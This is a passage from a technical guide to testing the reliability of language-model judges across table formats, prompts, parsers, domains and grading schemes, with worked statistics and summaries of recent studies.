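2. Choose one part of the prompt to vary (the context, the candidate or the rubric) and keep the rest identical. If the table and the rubric both switch to HTML, a drop in accuracy won't show which of them the judge misread.
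3. Store one master copy of the content and have a script write every rendering from it. A language model could change a number while converting the table.
4. Read each rendering back with a parser and compare it with the master copy, header by header and cell by cell.
5. Make a second copy of each item with one edit that reverses the correct verdict, and write this copy in the same formats.
6. Run the judge with the settings it will have in normal use. Send the prompts in one format twice, to learn how often the verdict changes when nothing else does. Save the raw replies.

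The same steps work for code and rubrics:

| Material | Equivalent versions | How to check them | Edit that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue table | Markdown, CSV, JSON, HTML | Parse each version and compare all headers and cells | Change the Q3 figure from 135 to 165 |
| Python function | New line breaks, no comments, renamed variables | Compare the syntax trees, allowing for the new names, and run the same tests | Delete `- 1` from the loop's limit |
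| Rubric | List, table, JSON | Recover the same pairs of score and description | Replace "every statement" with "at least one statement" |

(The last edit only reverses the verdict if the summary contains both a true and a false statement.)

The tester needs to decide in advance how the parsing step will handle missing values. CSV has no standard way to distinguish a missing value from empty text, so a `null` for Q4 may be lost when a record is converted to CSV and back. The tester can write "no data" in every format or leave such records out.

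A parser also can't detect whether row order matters to the claim. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) checked their rewritten tables by recovering the original from each one. They still had to exclude claims with words such as "first" and "last" from their main count of changed verdicts, because shuffling the rows can change whether such a claim is true.

### What to report

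| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy per format | Share of correct verdicts in each rendering |
| Worst-format accuracy | The lowest of those figures |
| Flip rate | Share of items whose verdict differs between two renderings |
| Repeat flip rate | Share of items whose verdict differs between two identical prompts |
| Sensitivity | Share of items on which the judge is right about both the original and the edited copy |
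| Unparseable outputs | Share of replies from which software can't extract a valid verdict |

A judge's accuracy on its worst format matters most when users choose the format. When the test covers many formats, this figure tends to come out slightly too low, because the lowest of several noisy scores is low partly by chance. Retesting the judge on that format with new items corrects for this.

The flip rate and the share of readable replies don't measure whether a judge's verdicts are correct. A judge that always returns 1 has a flip rate of 0% for any pair of formats, and all its replies are readable. But its accuracy is only 50% if half the items deserve a 1, and its sensitivity is always 0%, because each original and its edited copy need opposite verdicts.

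### A worked example with two formats

In an invented example, a judge grades 200 items twice, once with each item's table in Markdown and once with it in HTML. It grades 176 items correctly in Markdown and 160 in HTML.

| | Right in HTML | Wrong in HTML | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in Markdown | 152 | 24 | 176 |
| Wrong in Markdown | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge's accuracy is 88% (176 of 200) in Markdown and 80% (160 of 200) in HTML. The gap is 8 percentage points, and worst-format accuracy is 80%.

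The judge was right only in Markdown on 24 items and only in HTML on 8, so the gap is (24 − 8) / 200 = 8%. The flip rate for correctness counts both groups, so it is (24 + 8) / 200 = 16%. The gap is smaller because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With two possible verdicts, the verdicts flip at the same rate as correctness. On a scale from 1 to 5, they could flip more often, because a judge could move from one wrong score to another.

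The judge was right in both formats on only 152 items, or 76%. This is the relevant figure for a developer who needs correct verdicts regardless of format.

McNemar's test asks whether the gap could be chance. It ignores the 168 items with the same result in both formats, since they don't favour either one. If the formats were equally good, each of the other 32 items would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, and we'd expect about 16 on each. The statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

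(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8.0

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and a value of 8.0 or more about 0.5% of the time. An exact calculation, which is safer with few changed items, gives 0.7%. So the judge very probably does worse with HTML on items like these. The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. With the same flip rate, a test would need about 800 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap half as large.

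Treating the two runs as separate samples of 200 would give a statistic of only 4.8, because it would ignore that both runs used the same items.

McNemar's test can't replace the flip rate. If the judge had been right on 16 items only in Markdown and on 16 others only in HTML, the accuracy gap and the test statistic would both be 0, but one verdict in six would still depend on the format.

For more than two formats, Cochran's Q tests them all at once, and McNemar's test can then compare each pair. Four formats make six pairs, so one pair could easily look significant by chance. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest of the six probabilities to be below 5% / 6, the next below 5% / 5, and so on. The 0.7% in the example would still pass, since 5% / 6 is about 0.8%.

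### What happened on 2,000 claims about tables

Zhang, Ye and Zha ran this test without the edited copies. They used 2,000 claims from TabFact, a dataset in which a model must decide whether a table supports or refutes a claim. This is the same task as checking "Revenue rose every quarter".

Three of the seven models were ordinary language models. The other four were "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The original tables had a header line and a # between cells. Each of the ten rewrites put the tables into one of five other formats, shuffled or reversed the rows or columns, or swapped rows with columns.

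| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, HTML | Repeat flip rate | Flip rate, HTML | Changed by at least one of ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 89.7% | 90.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 19.3% |
| Kev-27B (decision model) | 88.8% | 89.4% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Clef (decision model) | 85.0% | 87.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% | 23.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 78.7% | 80.9% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 38.3% |
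| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 80.7% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 33.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 79.0% | 78.8% | 13.5% | 15.2% | 60.8% |

Qwen3.8-27B had exactly the same accuracy in both formats, although about 130 of its 2,000 verdicts changed. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this effect of format.

GPT-6 Luna shows why the repeat flip rate is necessary. It changed 13.5% of its verdicts when the prompt was identical, which could account for most of its 15.2% for HTML, the result that looks worst in the table. Zhang, Ye and Zha ran this model at a setting that adds randomness. Even its 60.8% in the last column could be mostly noise, because ten independent repeats, each with a 13.5% chance of a change, would alter 77% of verdicts at least once. Llama 3.3 70B almost never changed its verdict on a repeat, so its 33.7% must come largely from the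 tables.

Swapping rows and columns lowered accuracy more than any change of format did, from 80.5% to 74.1% for Llama and from 82.5% to 77.0% for Qwen. No model lost more than two points with Markdown, CSV or HTML. For recent models like these, the choice among common formats seems to matter little on average, though it can still change individual verdicts. Similarly, *LTEM* (2026), which proposes an extended version of Markdown, reports average scores of 0.808 with CSV and 0.812 with HTML on questions about tables.

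The effects are much larger when users upload files. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, gave four commercial document services the same 1,000 records as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV. On average, 41% of the decisions differed between at least two formats. On one set of patient records, accuracy fell from 93% with plain text to 68% with CSV. One service scored 55.4% on medical exam questions in Markdown and 57.2% in JSON, but its answers to 16.1% of the questions differed between the two formats.

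These services answered questions and made recommendations rather than acting as judges, and they ran older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of the 41% may be noise, since in one setting only 11% of decisions stayed the same over three identical runs. But the study also tested the software each service uses to open a file and pass its contents to the model, which a prompt-only test misses. That software may split or rearrange a CSV file before the model reads it. A developer whose judge accepts uploads should therefore test it with uploads.

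Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also recorded which facts each service cited. In 25% of cases, the cited evidence changed substantially with the format, and in over a third of those, the decision stayed the same. Comparing cited evidence across formats would be worth adding to the test for a judge that has to explain its verdicts.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library from the research organisation RAND that generates tests for any judge and benchmark, so developers don't have to build every test themselves. A language model writes the altered items, a second model can check them, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one.

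The library has these tests:

- **Label flip:** rewrite a response so that the correct verdict is reversed.
- **Layout:** add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces within lines, or indent the start of lines.
- **Paraphrase:** change the wording and keep the meaning.
- **Length:** make the response longer or shorter with the same content.
- **Repetition:** send identical items again.
- **Score levels:** write new responses that deserve each score on a scale.
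- **Agent transcripts:** edit the log of an agent's work so that it breaks the rubric, or so that it meets it.

Dev and colleagues tested the library with four models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the benchmarks contain prose. Persuade has school essays scored from 1 to 6, while FORTRESS (misuse that threatens public safety) and HarmBench (harmful content) mainly require a yes or no. The figures are the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

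| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical items repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout: blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Layout: spaces within lines | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Layout: indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer response | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter response | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
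| Label flip | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Score levels | 68.0% | not tested | not tested |

(The table in the paper numbers the layout tests without naming them. The names here follow the order in which the text lists them.)

On Persuade and HarmBench, all three layout changes scored below paraphrase. Dev and colleagues conclude that changing the formatting hurts reliability more than changing the wording does, but on FORTRESS the result was reversed.

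The finding is weaker than it looks because the scores measure agreement with an expected verdict. A judge that already disagreed with the essay's official score will fail the layout test even if the layout has no effect on its verdict. The row for identical items is the natural baseline, assuming that Dev and colleagues scored it the same way. Against this baseline, the three layout changes lowered scores by an average of 13 points on HarmBench and 5 on FORTRESS. They did not lower scores on Persuade, where the changed essays averaged 42.5% and the unchanged essays scored 37.5%.

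Counting exact matches also gives a near miss the same weight as a large error. The paper reports the average distance between the judges' scores and the expected ones on Persuade, and this measure ranks the changes in a different order. Averaged over the four judges, the distance was 0.5 points with extra spaces, 0.7 with indentation, 0.95 with paraphrases and 1.3 with blank lines.

Dev and colleagues also used tiny samples, with 10 items from each of the prose benchmarks. With 10 items and a true rate of 60%, one judge's score has a standard error of about 15 points, and averaging over four judges helps only a little because all four graded the same items. Some of the HarmBench scores, such as 53.33%, can't come from one verdict on each of 10 items, and the paper doesn't explain them. The results are a good reason to run layout tests on a larger sample, but they don't establish that layout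 is generally worse than paraphrase.

On FORTRESS, the judges matched the expected verdict on 83% of the unchanged items, which alone would have made them look dependable. In the label-flip row, where responses had been rewritten to reverse the expected verdict, they matched the new verdict only half the time, which is no better than chance.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, supplied 16 agent transcripts for each test. Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 for this benchmark because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama each recognised 14 of the 16 transcripts edited to break the rubric, and Opus recognised 11. On the transcripts edited to meet the rubric, Gemini got 12 right and the others each got 15. Both gaps are three transcripts. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts edited to break the rubric by hand, partly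 because the model that wrote them tended to avoid adding harmful behaviour.

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average score on FORTRESS and HarmBench, and its cost per percentage point was about a twentieth of Claude's. Price alone was a poor predictor of reliability. The ranking itself is of little use now because all of these judges are from 2024 or 2025.

The layout tests changed spacing and indentation in prose, where they don't affect the meaning. Applying these edits to code would be a mistake, because they can change what it does. In the repaired revenue function, with `- 1` deleted, indenting the last line, `return True`, by one level moves it inside the loop. The function then stops after the first rise and returns True for 120, 150 and 135. In YAML, a format for records, indentation shows which field belongs to which, so moving "unit" to the left can detach it from "revenue". A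 judge might be right to change its verdict after such an edit. For code, it is safer to run an automatic formatter and then compare the syntax trees, as in step 4. Some of the spacing changes in *reWordBench* would also need this check before anyone applied them to code.

### Changing the prompt and finding doubtful verdicts

The wording around the items can matter as much as their format. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the same 10 questions with two equivalent prompts and ran each prompt 20 times per question. The answer a judge preferred most often differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Randomness explains less of this difference between majorities than it would between single verdicts, but ten questions is a very small sample.

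*JudgeSense* (2026) is larger, with 880 items and 25 judges, and compares agreement under reworded requests with each judge's agreement with itself. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 for scores on an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 for the others. This fits RAND's lower figures for essays scored from 1 to 6, because a small change in the input more easily moves a judge to a neighbouring score when it has more scores to choose from.

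The output format a prompt requests is also part of the judge's input. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge based on Qwen3.5-397B graded 300 conversations twice, first giving its verdict between tags and then in a JSON object that began with the evidence and reasoning. The verdict changed in 24 cases, or 8%. The second prompt also included an instruction to reason before deciding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of JSON, and some of the 24 verdicts might have changed if the same prompt had been run again. Verdicts from other judge models differed from this one's more often, in 10 to 23% of cases.

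These figures describe a judge's average performance, but a developer with 10,000 verdicts would also want to know which ones to send to a person. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a score for choosing them that needs no correct labels. On two of the paper's five benchmarks, five judges compared each pair of answers under six conditions, using both answer orders with each of three rubrics. The standard rubric tells the judge to pick the better answer, the strict one to reject any answer with a material error, and the third to check the facts first.

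The method starts from the probability p that a judge gives to answer A, and splits it into parts:

log [p / (1 − p)] = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ꜀ + κⱼ꜀ + error

Here qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on item i, aⱼ is how strongly judge j follows it, and bⱼ is judge j's general leaning towards A. The effect of condition c on all judges is δ꜀, and κⱼ꜀ is its extra effect on judge j. Three warning signs follow from the fitted model:

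- U is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
- C is high when a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers predict, or when the judges are unsure themselves.
- S is high when changing the conditions moves the probabilities a lot.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the risk score combines them:

Risk = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3)

One item had percentiles of 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which give a risk of 1 − (0.017 × 0.033 × 0.167)^(1/3), or about 0.955. Four of the five judges agreed on this item and were wrong. In another case, the whole panel chose A while the human label was B. That verdict would have ranked as the safest possible under a simple vote count, but swapping the answers changed the judges' probabilities so much that the item had a risk of 0.967.

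Over five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. Among the half of the items with the lowest risk, 14.7% were wrong. When Ba and colleagues instead selected half of the items by the uncertainty of the panel's average probability, the simplest good alternative, 17.4% were wrong. Most of the benefit therefore comes from setting aside uncertain items, and the full model adds less. Two of the benchmarks had no changed conditions, so S did not contribute to their results.

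Ba and colleagues didn't vary the format of tables, but their method could test this by treating Markdown, CSV and HTML as three conditions. The bigger obstacle is that the method needs the probability of each verdict, which many commercial services don't provide.

The results of Zhang, Ye and Zha suggest that confidence would help identify stable verdicts on tables. Among the quarter of claims on which Jev, Clef and Kev-27B were most confident, only 2.5 to 4.6% of verdicts changed under any rewrite of the table, compared with 18 to 23% for all claims. Asking a language model to state its confidence was nearly useless. For Qwen3.8-27B, 29.2% of the verdicts with the highest stated confidence changed, slightly more than the 27.4% for all claims. Drawing ten answers and counting how many agreed with the original worked much better, with 9.7% of the highest-confidence verdicts changing, but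 it took ten times the computation.

Neither method can find stable errors. On 4 to 5% of the claims, the decision models gave a wrong verdict that no rewrite changed. Finding these errors requires items with known labels.

### Replies that software can't read

A judge can reach the right verdict and still fail because the software can't extract it. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge code comments that other models had written in five human languages. The judges had to reply in JSON. Some replies had broken syntax, some repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and some were refusals that weren't in the required format.

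Most judges rarely failed, but gpt-oss-20b failed on more than 20% of prompts. Qwen3-VL-235B was nearly perfect in most settings, but it often failed in Greek when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the same prompt, it returned valid JSON with empty fields more than 60% of the time in Polish and more than 80% of the time in Dutch. The empty fields disappeared with another prompt. These replies would have passed a syntax check, so the software should also check that each required field has a value and that the score is on the scale.

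The format of the input table seems to matter much less here. In *LTEM*, refusals and invalid answers together made up 0.31% of replies with CSV tables and 0.41% with HTML. However, the task was answering questions rather than judging.

Sometimes the parser is at fault. When Zhang, Ye and Zha rephrased a classification task as a yes/no question, 54.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies counted as invalid, and its score fell from 46.2 to 19.6. Most of its replies were "Yes" or "Yes.", which the strict parser rejected. With a parser that ignored capitalization and a final full stop, only 13.0% of its decisions differed from the original ones.

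Renaming the two permitted answers had a similar effect on GPT-6 Luna in the TabFact test. Its accuracy dropped from 79.0% to 47.0%, and 43.7% of its outputs were invalid. If all the invalid outputs were counted as wrong, the model was right on about 83% of the claims it answered validly. It could still check claims against tables, but often didn't use the new labels.

The software that processes a judge's replies can distort the results further. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts over several rounds, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. They later found that their program recorded a vote for answer A when it couldn't read a judge's first reply, and kept the judge's previous vote when it couldn't read a later one. They hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the rise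 came from the debate.

Recording A for every unreadable reply can make a judge appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, but 40% of its first-round replies are unreadable. Recording A for those is right about half the time, so measured accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If every second-round reply is readable, measured accuracy rises to 80%.

Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how many replies the parser could read, what happened to the rest and how many items remained. When they compared two judges, they applied McNemar's test only to items where the parser could read both judges' replies. For a comparison of formats, it makes sense to calculate the results twice, once counting unreadable replies as errors and once leaving those items out.

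In the earlier example, 24 items were right only in Markdown and 8 only in HTML. Suppose the HTML reply was unreadable on 12 of those 24. Leaving those 12 out reduces the split to 12 against 8, and McNemar's statistic falls from 8.0 to (12 − 8)² / 20 = 0.8, a difference that chance could easily produce. Accuracy on the remaining 188 items is 87% in Markdown and 85% in HTML. The HTML version would still be worse for users, who lose those 12 verdicts, but the first thing to fix would be the reply format or the parser.

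## Testing a judge on new domains and grading schemes

Developers rarely use a judge on exactly the kind of material they validated it on. Suppose a team checks a judge on summaries of news articles, which it has to pass or fail, and then has it score summaries of quarterly accounts from 1 to 5. If its agreement with human graders drops, there are three possible causes:

- **New subject matter.** Accounts follow conventions that news articles don't. For example, accountants often write a loss of 135 as (135).
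- **A new grading scheme.** The judge now has to choose among five scores instead of two labels.
- **A new input format.** The evidence is now in tables.

The remedies differ too. Adding a note on accounting conventions might fix the first problem, going back to yes/no questions might fix the second, and rendering the tables differently might fix the third. Researchers often call any such test "out of domain" or "out of distribution", so it helps to check what changed.

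### Separating subject matter from format

The simplest way to separate two changes is to test all four combinations. In this invented example, a judge checks claims against evidence:

| | Prose | Tables | Loss from tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Financial | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
| Loss from finance | 2 points | 14 points | |

Tables lower the judge's score by 6 points on general material and by 18 on financial material. The difference, (88 − 70) − (90 − 84) = 12 points, is called an interaction. Financial tables lower the score by 12 points more than the separate effects of finance and tables added together.

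No single comparison reveals this. A tester who started from general prose and changed one thing at a time would find losses of 6 and 2 points, and would expect 82% on financial tables. A tester who compared only general prose with financial tables would find a loss of 20 points but couldn't say where it came from. (The interaction isn't just a matter of scale. Tables multiply the error rate by 1.6 on general material and by 2.5 on financial material.)

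A judge might do worse on financial tables because they use conventions not found in other tables, such as putting losses in brackets, or because they are larger. The tester should therefore match the tables from the two domains by size and by the number of cells needed to check each claim. To compare tables with prose, the tester can use a script to write out every table as sentences, so that both versions contain the same facts and deserve the same verdict.

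Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data. With 200 separate items in each of the four groups, the 95% interval around the 12-point interaction runs from about 2 to 22 points. With 100 per group, it includes zero. Using the same facts in both formats usually narrows the interval because each fact is compared with itself, as in McNemar's test.

### Judges trained on one grading scheme

Adding a second grading scheme gives eight combinations, and their scores are harder to compare because the chance of guessing correctly differs between schemes. A guess is right 50% of the time when a judge picks one of two candidates, but only 20% of the time when it has to match a score from 1 to 5. One solution is to turn both schemes into a choice between two candidates. The judge scores each candidate separately, software records which scored higher, and the tester compares this with the judge's direct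 choice.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus (the predecessor of Prometheus 2) scores one answer from 1 to 5, and Auto-J was trained to do both. They changed each judge's usual prompt as little as possible. The first three columns show the percentage of verdicts that matched the label, and the last shows the Pearson correlation between scores.

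| Judge | JudgeLM test (pairwise) | PandaLM test (pairwise) | Auto-J test (pairwise) | Prometheus test (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing directly | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
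| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges overfit to the grading schemes they were trained on. The clearest case is Prometheus, which beat GPT-4 at scoring but did worse than random guessing when it had to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. JudgeLM and PandaLM were far behind GPT-3.5 at scoring.

Prometheus failed partly because it had trouble following instructions. When it scored the answers separately and software compared the scores, its accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. It could still tell better answers from worse ones to some extent, but couldn't show this in the new grading scheme. Moving to another team's pairwise data also did less harm in some cases, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

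The judges had also become less able to adapt to new prompts. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format, with no reasoning before the verdict, even when the prompt asked for it. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt cut its accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%.

Huang and colleagues argue that training on one task with a fixed template turns a language model into a classifier for that task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about one-twentieth the size of the 7B judges, on the judges' training data. It can only output a label or a number, yet it reached 81.3% on the JudgeLM test and 72.3% on PandaLM's. It did much worse on Auto-J's test, possibly because many items were too long for it.

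In another experiment, researchers gave Auto-J criteria for a single quality, such as factual accuracy. On a set of question-answer pairs, it was right 58.3% of the time with the factuality prompt and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt, so the criterion seems to have had no effect. The researchers found the same pattern on most tests and concluded that the judge no longer understood such instructions. But on the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench, a prompt about safety raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the criterion must have had some effect there.

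As a remedy, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate the half of the items on which a judge was least confident. They measured confidence by how strongly the judge's probabilities favoured a few tokens, compared with those of the model it was trained from. Using GPT-4 for these items raised JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because all four judges use open models from 2023. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which favours GPT-4 and judges trained on its verdicts.

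### New questions and newer responders

Even if the grading scheme stays the same, a judge will be given both new questions and answers from newer models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates these two changes with a two-by-two design. It uses olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and divides the models that answered them into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%.

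Each test item pairs a right answer with a wrong answer from the same model. The judge gets credit only if it picks the right one in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows Mistral-24B's results after DPO training on answers from older models, with its results before that training in brackets.

| | Answers from older models | Answers from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions seen in training | 76.6% (41.0%) | 72.2% (37.7%) |
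| New questions | 68.6% (40.8%) | 65.4% (38.0%) |

All the answers were new to the judge, including those to familiar questions. It scored lower on new questions than on familiar ones, by 8.0 points with older models and 6.8 with newer ones. The untrained model did about equally well on both sets, so the new questions weren't inherently harder. The trained judge may have memorized solutions during training, which would let it check an answer's last line without following the argument.

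The judge lost 4.4 points when judging newer models' answers to familiar questions and 3.2 points when the questions were also new. These losses differ by only 1.2 points, so the effect of newer models depends little on whether the questions are new. Singh and colleagues find a similar loss for every judge and training method, and conclude that judges struggle with newer models. But the untrained Mistral-24B also lost 3.3 and 2.7 points, so most of the loss may occur only because stronger models' errors are harder to spot. The smaller Ministral-8B lost 4.7 points on new questions without training, more than any of its trained versions.

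Retraining gives better evidence because the test items stay the same. When Singh and colleagues trained Mistral-24B on answers from newer models instead of older ones, its accuracy on newer models' answers to new questions rose from 65.4% to 69.7%. Across three models and three training methods, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points. (The paper reports a gain of 7.6 points for Mistral-24B with DPO in its text, but 4.4 in its full results.) On older models' answers, the retrained judges did nearly as well as the judges trained on those answers, with differences from −3.3 to +2.1 points.

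Training the old judge a little more on newer answers takes less compute than training a new one. Singh and colleagues report that this removes most of the new judge's advantage, but their full results don't support this on new questions. Mistral-24B reached only 66.1% on the newer models' answers, barely more than before.

The study repeated its main experiment with two of the models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and business, and the losses were smaller. However, no judge trained on mathematics had to grade law, so the study doesn't show what happens when the subject changes. It also used pairwise grading and the same judge prompt throughout. Training clearly carried over to new questions, since even the lowest score in the table is 27 points above the untrained model's.

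### When training lowers agreement elsewhere

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, found a less reassuring result when they changed the source of the data. They trained judges in English, Spanish and Basque on the Feedback Collection, the data behind the original Prometheus. They then tested them on RECON, which GPT-4o generated by the same method, and on FLASK, which has human scores. Both use scores from 1 to 5. These are the correlations in English for two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque:

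| Judge | RECON, before training | RECON, after | FLASK, before training | FLASK, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B | 0.526 | 0.841 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.803 | 0.900 | 0.594 | 0.440 |

(Other tables in the paper give the 70B judge 0.831 on RECON after training and 0.524 on FLASK before it. The changes are then smaller but go in the same direction.)

Training improved both judges on familiar data but made the larger one worse on FLASK. The larger judge gave more answers the top score with each pass through the training data. It improved slightly on conciseness and readability but declined on logical correctness and factual accuracy, which matter most when a judge checks claims against a table. GPT-5.2 reached 0.684 on FLASK without extra training, higher than any other model tested.

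The smaller judge's improvement on FLASK is also less clear than its correlation suggests. Its ranking of the answers improved, but its mean squared error rose from 3.16 to 3.84, so its scores moved further from the human scores, which would be a drawback in a guardrail.

Zubiaga and colleagues call FLASK "out-of-domain", but both test sets contain general instructions. They differ mainly in where the questions came from and who labelled them. A judge may partly learn GPT-4o's grading habits, which would raise its score on a test set from the same source. Developers should compare a trained judge with its untrained base model on independently labelled data before assuming that training helped.

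### Selene Mini: one judge for three grading schemes

The company Atla released Selene Mini in January 2025 as a general-purpose judge. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes how Atla fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, covering scores, pairwise choices and labels such as yes and no. The data went through these steps:

1. Atla kept only datasets published after 2023 and left out their test splits. For four of the largest datasets, it also used a reward model to remove low-quality examples.
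2. For each correct verdict, it chose an incorrect one. This was the opposite label or choice, or a score at least 2 points away.
3. A language model wrote a critique in favour of each verdict.
4. An automatic check removed examples whose critique of the correct verdict contradicted that verdict. This affected 0.8% of them.
5. Atla trained trial models on single datasets to decide which datasets to include.

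In 70% of the training pairs, the judge learned to write a critique before the verdict, and in the other 30% it learned to give only the verdict. The loss was

L = L_DPO + αL_NLL

with α = 1. The second term is the cross-entropy loss on the correct critique and verdict, as in GLIDER's training. It helps keep DPO from making the correct verdict less probable.

Atla tested the judge on 11 benchmarks. Averaging the published figures by grading scheme gives:

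| Scheme | Benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B | Selene Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (correlation) | 3 | 0.468 | 0.648 |
| Pairwise choices (accuracy) | 6 | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| Labels (accuracy) | 2 | 0.825 | 0.847 |

Training improved the judge under all three schemes and on 10 of the 11 benchmarks. On the other benchmark, a set of long answers to questions, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.8%. This contrasts clearly with the judges that Huang and colleagues tested, and fits the idea that training on several schemes prevents overfitting to one. But Selene Mini also had a newer base model and far more varied data, and Atla didn't train a version on one scheme alone for comparison.

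Selene Mini's overall average was 0.756, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 0.743. Atla calls the benchmarks out-of-distribution, but it doesn't describe any check for overlap with the training data. It also doesn't name the held-out datasets it used to choose the training mix. If those datasets included any of the 11 benchmarks, Selene Mini's scores would be slightly too high.

Two further tests used expert labels. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about public companies, the judge had to recognise hallucinated answers. Selene Mini was right 71.7% of the time and the untrained model 66.4%. About half the answers contained hallucinations, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. On CRAFT-MD, a set of medical conversations, training raised accuracy from 79% to 92% on whether the patient used medical terminology, from 62% to 68% on whether the conversation covered the relevant history,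 and from 51% to 62% on whether it allowed a likely diagnosis.

Atla also rewrote the judge's prompt for RewardBench in several formats, including Markdown and JSON. Selene Mini beat the untrained model in every format, and its accuracy varied little. (The report mentions six formats but names only five.)

| Test | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 benchmarks | Questions, sources and grading schemes, all together | The items that each judge received within a benchmark |
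| Financial and medical data | Whether the judge had been trained | Items, expert labels and prompt |
| Prompt formats | Layout of the prompt, and sometimes its wording or procedure | The pairs of responses and pairwise grading |

None of these tests isolates the effect of a new subject. The financial and medical results show that training helped in those fields, but without matching general items, they can't show how much accuracy the judge lost by moving to finance. The format test didn't convert any tables in the graded material. One of its formats also required the judge to list each response's strengths and weaknesses first, which changes the task as well as the layout. Atla doesn't report how often verdicts flipped between formats.

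### Building a held-out set

To find out how a judge copes with financial tables, a developer needs financial tables that played no part in its training or in the choice of its prompt. A random split of one dataset won't provide this. If ten claims concern the same annual report, some will probably end up in training and others in the test. The developer should instead hold out whole groups:

- **Domains.** Leave out finance entirely, along with close relatives such as accounting and tax.
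- **Templates.** Leave out some wordings of the criteria and some prompt layouts. If every training example asks "Is every statement supported by the table?", the judge may have learned to answer only that question.
- **Source datasets.** Leave out everything from at least one source, because its questions and labels share the habits of the people or models that made them.

Holding out all three at once shows how the judge performs in a completely new setting, but not which change caused any problems. To find the cause, the developer needs test sets that change one thing at a time and sets that combine the changes.

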